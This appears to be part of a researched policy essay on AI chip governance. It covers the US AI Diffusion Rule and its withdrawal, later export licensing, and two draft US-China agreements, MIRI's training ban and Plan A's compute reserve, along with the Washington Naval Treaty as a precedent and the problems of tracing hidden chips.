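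### The security case and the objections

BIS justified the rule on security grounds. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites intelligence and homeland security assessments that advanced models could help people develop chemical or biological weapons, mount cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries (BIS, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion of Advanced Artificial*, 2025).

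The caps were also supposed to reduce smuggling to China by leaving fewer spare chips in the middle group. This is a better argument for limiting unvetted buyers than for the 7% limit, which applied to companies that had already met the security standards. The Carnegie Endowment thought the 7% limit would do little for national security and recommended dropping it.

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* reports that defenders of the location limits argued they would change little at first, because well over half of the world's AI compute was already in the United States and the limits would only steer future growth. A status-quo baseline would appeal to the largest holders for the same reason. According to Rhodium Group, the limits were apparently aimed at the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which had ambitious plans.

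India and Israel complained about their exclusion from the favoured group. The rule also split the European Union, with ten members in the favoured group and 17 in the middle one. A large AI gigafactory in Portugal would have needed 100,000 H100e at full size, about twice the country's cap of 49,900, unless its owner obtained an authorisation. CSIS argued that telling a country it is unlikely to win is very different from forbidding it to try. Most middle-group countries would never have reached the cap, but all of them could resent it.

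The cap was also the same for every country in the middle group, so India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same allowance as Malta. The group had roughly 150 countries, and their caps added up to about 7.5 million H100e, more than the world had at the end of 2024. But countries could not trade their allowances, so most of that total would have gone unused while India ran out.

Nvidia objected that the rule would weaken American leadership in AI. It also had sales at stake, since Patel and colleagues estimate that a single investment of about $1 billion could use up a country's cap. Oracle wanted the government to "flood the zone" with American products, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Both companies had a commercial interest in the rule, as did the hyperscalers that would have gained from its limits.

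### Chips already installed

The rule's text contains no status-quo baseline for countries. BIS gave each middle-group country the same allowance for new chips and did not count anything exported before 2025 against it. Suppose one country had 60,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and another had none. A freeze would have kept them at those levels. Under the Diffusion Rule, they could have reached 109,900 and 49,900. The gap would still be 60,000, but the second country would have almost half as much as the first.

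The rule grandfathered existing chips by letting their owners keep them without using up any allowance. For approved operators, however, BIS counted older chips toward the total from which it calculated the 50%, 75% and 7% limits, with no exemption for those already abroad. An operator above 7% in some country could perhaps have left its chips running, because the wording forbids it to "transfer or install" more than the limit. It could not have added any there until its worldwide total had grown.

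BIS started counting imports on 1 January 2025, 12 days before it announced the rule. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May, but anything they imported before then would have reduced their allowance, so they had little reason to rush. Shipments already on their way on 15 May could continue under the old rules if they arrived by 16 June.

The rule treated replacement chips inconsistently. A company with a national authorisation did not have to count chips that had failed, or that it had lost or sold, towards its limit, so it could replace them. BIS described each country's cap as a limit on installed chips, but planned to measure it by adding up all the chips licensed since 2025, without subtracting those that had failed. A country that replaced 10,000 broken H100s might therefore have used up a fifth of its cap without gaining any compute.

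### The withdrawal and the rules since

On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule. It argued that the requirements would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with countries the rule had placed in a second tier. BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. CSIS had thought the new administration would more likely than not keep and expand the rule.

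The older controls on China, the Gulf and Central Asia remained. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes three guidance documents that BIS also issued the same day, on chips used to train Chinese models, on smuggling and on the use of Chinese AI chips. The guidance set no quotas, but an exporter that ignored its warnings could need a licence for a sale that would not otherwise require one, according to Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused but New Guidance Elevates*.

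The administration then negotiated with individual countries. This favoured G42, which was approved in November 2025 to receive up to 35,000 GB300s, about a third more than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed one company in the Emirates at that date. The Carnegie Endowment had warned that bilateral deals would be slow, and the first chips did take a year to reach the Emirates.

In March 2026, the press obtained a draft of a new worldwide licensing system whose requirements would have risen with the size of the order, as Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) recounts. Orders of fewer than 1,000 GB300s would have faced light requirements, and larger ones would have needed approval in advance. For orders of more than 200,000, the host government would have had to give security assurances and the recipient to invest in American AI. Tom's Hardware's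 *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules shoots down reports* notes that the Diffusion Rule never required investment. The US government withdrew the draft on 13 March. Three days later, it invited American companies to propose export packages that combine chips, data centres, models and applications.

Current rules rely on licences instead of national quotas. BIS reviews sales of some chips to China, such as the H200, case by case. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule that restricted renting to Chinese companies also restored licence requirements for the groups of countries that had faced them before, although approved recipients in the Emirates are exempt. BIS added Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, citing the risk of smuggling. India and Poland, which the Diffusion Rule would have capped, face no such general requirement.

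The November rule favours American companies in Southeast Asia even more than the Diffusion Rule did, because it exempts them in those five countries. Microsoft and Oracle have no 7% limit in Malaysia, while a Malaysian company needs a licence. But Oracle's data centre there for ByteDance could still need a licence, because ByteDance is Chinese.

### What carries over to a treaty

The Diffusion Rule capped other countries' imports while the United States kept buying without limit. A fixed allowance becomes a smaller share of the world's compute as the total grows. A middle-group country with 49,900 H100e would have had about 0.7% of the world's compute at the end of 2024, 0.25% a year later, and about 0.1% by the end of 2026. Under a treaty that froze every country's stock, its share would stay the same.

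India's complaint about the rule is uncertain evidence of how it would respond to a treaty. India might find a limit easier to accept if the United States had one too. But the Diffusion Rule allowed India 49,900 H100e of new chips, plus any that approved companies installed, while a freeze at existing stocks would allow none.

The location limits are more informative about a baseline. They were percentages of what each company already owned, so the largest owners got the largest allowances, even though BIS never assigned Google or Microsoft a quota by name. The limits also let these companies expand, which a freeze would not. An American operator that wanted more chips in Malaysia could earn the right by buying 13 times as many elsewhere, so the rule allowed and even encouraged unlimited growth in the world's compute.

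The rule's caps never came into force, so they provide no evidence on whether countries would comply with chip limits. BIS could also count chips through export licences, because nearly all advanced chips depended on American technology. Treaty inspectors would lack this advantage. If the treaty included China, they would also have to count Huawei's chips and the chips inside the United States, for which no export licence exists.

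## Two draft agreements and what they do with existing chips

Researchers outside government have drafted full agreements between the United States and China, and two of the most detailed treat chips very differently. The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of superhuman AI, would let owners keep their chips but restrict how they use them. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let the world's stock grow enormously and would divide a reserve of chips according to the balance before the deal. Neither would freeze each country's working stock at its present level.

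### A ban on large training runs

MIRI's draft comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries, and each would have a veto. The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

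| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |

The ban starts at a low level of training compute. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the permitted maximum to train, and leading models now take about a thousand times as much if David Sacks's estimate is right.

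To enforce these limits, the draft requires every cluster above 16 H100e to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Governments would have 120 days to register the location, type and serial number of each chip in these clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. At half their rated speed, the chips would need two years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, which is too long to be of much use to someone trying to evade the limits.

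The same arithmetic shows how little a large stock would help with legal training:

| Chips (H100e) | Example | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Largest undeclared cluster | 2 years |
| 1,000 | A small company | 12 days |
| 24,000 | The JUPITER supercomputer in Germany | 12 hours |
| 1 million | All official Chinese purchases through 2025 | 17 minutes |
| 5 million | Google at the end of 2025 | 3.4 minutes |

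The largest legal training run would take about 280,000 chip-hours, which cost roughly $560,000 at $2 an hour. Spreading a run that size over five million chips would be impractical and unnecessary. A big owner could still carry out more runs than a small one, but each run above 10²² operations would need approval and could use only techniques on an approved list. The limit on training therefore works like a ceiling that is the same for every owner, rather than a freeze on holdings.

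### Ownership and growth

The chips could remain privately owned, and large data centres could stay where they are. Small clusters might have to move into a bigger facility, where their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, provided it paid compensation.

Registering chips would not give a country the right to more chips later, so China's right to future chips would be the same whether or not it declared the ones smugglers had brought in. That removes one reason to exaggerate its stock, but China might still hide chips to protect the smugglers or supply a secret project.

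Stocks could also grow. The coalition would monitor every factory that makes AI chips but would normally approve sales within and between member countries. Its Executive Council could limit annual production to what members need for replacements and "modest expansion". The council's only members at first would be the United States and China, and it would act by consensus, so production would have no limit unless both agreed to one.

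Even a limit on production would not fix each country's share of the world's chips. Suppose the world makes 5 million H100e a year, enough to replace a stock of 20 million every four years. If China bought half of one year's output, it would more than double the roughly 2 million H100e it has now. American companies could probably outbid Chinese ones, and the draft's articles on chips don't oblige the United States to lift its export controls. But a buyer's share would depend on its money and on export licences, not on its holdings on the baseline date.

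The draft comes closer to a freeze in chipmaking. Any transfer of the machines that make AI chips, even within one country, would need the council's consent. The United States and China could each block new machines for the other's factories. The draft also restricts research into better chips and chipmaking methods. Huawei might therefore stay behind Nvidia while the agreement lasted, unless the coalition's technical body allowed it to catch up.

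Countries that stayed outside the coalition would fare worse, because members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them. A Gulf state with a half-built data centre campus would have to join to get the chips to fill it, although the United States and China would control the council.

### What owners would keep and lose

Owners would keep the income from running existing models. Services such as ChatGPT could continue, and cloud companies could keep renting out chips. But owners would need to find other uses for many chips now used for research. The five largest developers used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. If half of that went to research, as it does at OpenAI, up to 3 million H100e could become available to serve customers. Rental prices might fall for a while, whereas a freeze on chip stocks would raise them.

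The largest loss would be the advantage in training, because Google could no longer use its millions of chips to train a model that smaller competitors could not afford to build. Developers whose revenue depends on releasing better models every few months would suffer more than cloud companies with many kinds of customers.

Yet the developers with the best existing models would gain protection from newcomers. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Their developers could keep running them, but nobody could legally train another on that scale. The draft therefore grandfathers models more strictly than chips. Some of these models are free to download, which weakens the protection, but most of the best ones are not.

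Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". American companies would keep their chips and current models but could not use them to pull further ahead, and Chinese inspectors could veto even medium-sized American training runs. How much the United States would give up depends on how long its lead would otherwise last. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. Without any pause, the United States might keep its lead for years, or turn it into a decisive advantage.

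The United States would also keep a large advantage if the agreement collapsed. With about seven times China's compute, it could resume large training runs immediately. Under a limit on holdings, a country that wanted to expand would first have to make or buy more chips. Scher and colleagues recognise this weakness in their draft, but they chose to keep the chips and rely on inspectors. Destroying existing chips and the factories that make them could add a decade or more to the time a defector would need, but it would also end the useful work chips do now.

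That choice could still leave owners with chips they can't use. An operator would have to switch off a facility's chips if inspectors could not confirm that the facility was obeying the rules. The draft cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop monitoring hardware that a hostile government could not easily defeat. Until then, inspectors would have to work inside the data centres.

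The permission to run existing models rests on Scher and colleagues' judgement in August 2025 that there was no clear sign running them could substantially speed up work on superintelligence. Amodei's proposed waiting period before a new model helps improve its successor reflects concern about that kind of use. If negotiators shared this concern, they would have to restrict how owners run models as well as how they train them, and owners would lose some of the income from running them.

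### Plan A's reserve

The AI Futures Project published its plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026 as a scenario that runs to 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without a deal and in 2040 with one.

*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), written by a contributor to the plan, explains the main steps. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both can audit. Companies continue to train models, but under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans and use those models to work on safety.

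Under Plan A, the stock of chips keeps growing. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from Forethought, a research organisation that broadly supports the plan, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Inspectors can guard chips, whereas a secret project could easily copy better algorithms. More chips also let developers use safer but less efficient methods.

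This creates an obvious danger if the deal fails, because both sides would then have far more compute to race with. The plan's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each side could destroy the other's data centres if it detected a serious violation, knowing that the other could respond in kind. Both would keep some chips in "cold storage", safe from this destruction, and the reserve would follow the balance before the deal. Forethought reports the plan's figures:

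| | Share of the reserve | Share of working compute in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| Rest of the world | 12% | 45% |
| American compute for each Chinese unit | 10 | 1.75 |

The reserve is thus a status-quo baseline that takes effect only if the deal fails. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute before the deal, the reserve is the same size, and the working stock grows ten-thousandfold:

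| | Before the deal | Working stock in 2040 | After mutual destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80 | 350,000 | 80 |
| China | 8 | 200,000 | 8 |
| Rest of the world | 12 | 450,000 | 12 |
| Gap between the United States and China | 72 | 150,000 | 72 |

While the deal lasts, everyone has far more compute than before, but the American share falls by more than half. If the deal fails, the United States regains its ten-to-one advantage, which should make it less afraid of signing, while China would know that it might return to its original position.

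The reserve also affects how willing each side would be to punish a violation. Forethought points out that mutual destruction would reduce China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth. China might therefore hesitate to destroy American data centres even if it caught the United States cheating. On the same figures, the United States would have the opposite incentive, since its relative position would improve if the deal collapsed. But it would also lose more than 99.9% of its compute in this example, so it would want a collapse only if it cared a great deal about its compute relative to China's.

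An equal reserve would remove this asymmetry. But the United States would have little reason to accept it, because if the deal failed, China would be left with a parity it did not have before.

### What would erode the American lead

Several other parts of Plan A favour the countries that are behind. Companies would have to publish their research, so a developer in China or India could use methods discovered in California. Owning more chips would still help, but nobody could combine the largest stock with secret algorithms. The AI models would also be available worldwide.

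After mutual destruction, China would return to 8% of the reserve but keep everything it had learned about algorithms through publication. Forethought expects that China would probably have caught up in chip technology too. A reserve based on the old ratio would therefore restore only part of America's old lead. Forethought worries that this could let China win a later race, and would like versions of the plan that do more to preserve the present balance.

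The plan also includes permit auctions that help pay for a dividend to citizens, according to Buteau's summary in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. The auctions would pass some of the gain from scarcity to the public, although the richest companies could still buy the most permits.

The plan's most unusual provision has the United States put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China put its own in Canada. The chips also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep working. If the treaty counted chips by host country, the United States would have almost none, so its 35% share must refer to chips it owns or controls. But China could switch those chips off, so owning them would be worth much less than it is today.

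Forethought doubts that the threat of destruction would work. A violator might finish a rapid round of AI development within days, before the other side noticed. A government that did notice might not act, because it would lose its own data centres in return. To stop the violator from rebuilding, that government would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that by then did much of the world's work.

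Forethought therefore leans towards the opposite approach, at least at first, which is to ban new compute and chip factories and let capabilities improve slowly through software. It cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute would make an uncontrolled burst of AI progress about five times faster, so a hundredfold increase would make it 25 times faster and a ten-thousandfold increase about 600 times. Governments could add chips later, but they would find it very hard to give up chips their economies had come to depend on.

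This alternative would freeze the world's working stock of chips. Unless the parties also redistributed chips, the pre-deal shares of 80%, 8% and 12% would apply to everyday use and not just to a reserve. The freeze would better protect the American lead, but China would have less reason to sign. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, partly because improved software could leak to secret projects and might be harder to control.

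### Decisions that Plan A leaves open

Critics argue that Plan A describes the monitoring in detail but leaves the bargaining largely unresolved. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* lists open questions that include who keeps the lead, who gets access to frontier research and who sets the capability limits. Friedman sees no obvious compromise. A deal that let China catch up would be attractive to Beijing but hard for Washington to accept, while one that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

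The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a similar objection about disputes between governments. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company discovers a way for AI models to keep learning after their release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and after they threaten and bargain, Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. The plan offers no vote, court or arbitrator for such cases. Its general principle is that a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", decides what is unsafe.

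One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure. He thought published research and the threat of mutual destruction would still improve on the present situation. Even if he is right, governments would want to know how they could settle a dispute before putting their most valuable infrastructure within a rival's reach. As Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked what they were doing, without even a global regulator.

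The same difficulty applies to the distribution of chips. A scenario can show the American share falling from 80% to 35%, but a treaty would need a rule for who may buy each year's output. If the United States kept getting 80% of new chips, its share would never fall. If it got much less, its companies would ask why they had to buy fewer chips while others caught up.

Plan A does propose numerical limits on some uses of compute. The critical essay describes three tiers, according to how much privacy users have:

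| Protection of users' prompts and answers | Worldwide limit (H100e) |
|---|---|
| The provider stores nothing | 100,000 |
| Partial, probabilistic protection | 100 million |
| No such protection | 100 billion |

The highest limit is 5,000 times the number of H100e sold by the end of 2025. These limits would determine how privately people can use AI, but not which country or company owns the chips.

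Friedman reports that Plan A's writers individually put the chance of the plan happening at between 3% and 15%, and the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. Given that risk of collapse or impairment, the division of the reserve is important.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Governments have signed a treaty based on existing strength before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships and battlecruisers by total tonnage:

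| Country | Limit (tons) | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France and Italy, each | 175,000 | 33% |

The American proposal had started from the main naval powers' existing fleets, including ships under construction. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for declaring inventories and for setting limits below current levels, since the parties had to scrap dozens of large ships.

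Japan's naval experts objected to the ratio and wanted 70% of American strength. Japan accepted 60% after the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Japan also could not easily afford to match American shipbuilding. The agreement on fortifications made an unequal limit more acceptable to Japan, and access to research or chips might do the same for China.

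The negotiators also argued over unfinished ships. The American proposal would have scrapped the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* as incomplete, but Japan insisted that it was finished and kept it. In return, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. A chip treaty would lead to the same argument over a data centre that was almost ready on the baseline date, and the compromise might again be to allow every party more chips.

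Resentment of the ratio grew in Japan. In December 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice needed to leave the treaty. At a new conference in London, it demanded a common upper limit for the largest navies, and it walked out in January 1936 when the others refused. The Washington limits expired at the end of that year.

The precedent is discouraging for a freeze on chips, because China would start with a much worse ratio than the 60% that Japan eventually rejected. On the customs-based estimates, China has about 14% as much compute as the United States, and Plan A's reserve would give it 10%. But the ratio alone doesn't explain Japan's withdrawal, which also followed a broader turn towards militarism and expansion. And the limits lasted more than 14 years, longer than the decade Plan A needs.

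### Whether AI has anything like tonnage

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, objects that AI has nothing like naval tonnage to count. The number of chips is a weaker guide to an AI model's capability than tonnage was to a battleship's strength, because capability also depends on data and algorithms. Anyone with a model's files can also copy it.

Progress in algorithms strengthens this objection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would have needed 243 times as many at the start. A fixed limit on chips or training would therefore allow increasingly capable models. For this reason, their draft also restricts research, which is much harder to observe than a data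 centre.

Supporters of counting chips can reply that a treaty needs to measure only the hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that AI chips are very different from those in phones and laptops, and that an H100 costs $40,000. Linking hundreds of small chips is a poor substitute because they have too little memory and exchange data too slowly. Even Friedman, who doubts that governments could trust each other's declarations of compute, agrees that large data centres and advanced chip factories are easier to observe than software development.

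Navies had measured tonnage in different ways, so the Washington treaty defined a "standard displacement" that left out fuel and reserve water for the boilers. The MIRI draft similarly defines a standard unit for chips, the H100-equivalent, as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It adds a limit on memory so that nobody can evade the 16-chip threshold by using slower chips with a lot of memory.

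Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100e are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If the total stock were 20 million H100e, the untraced 1.5% would be 300,000 H100e, about as many as in Colossus 1.

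The two proposals differ on how much that remainder matters. Under Plan A, the legal stock would grow so much that 300,000 hidden H100e would soon be a tiny fraction of it, and the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Scher and colleagues argue that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters. If 300,000 H100e were enough to build a dangerous model, they could still be used to build one however large the legal stock became.
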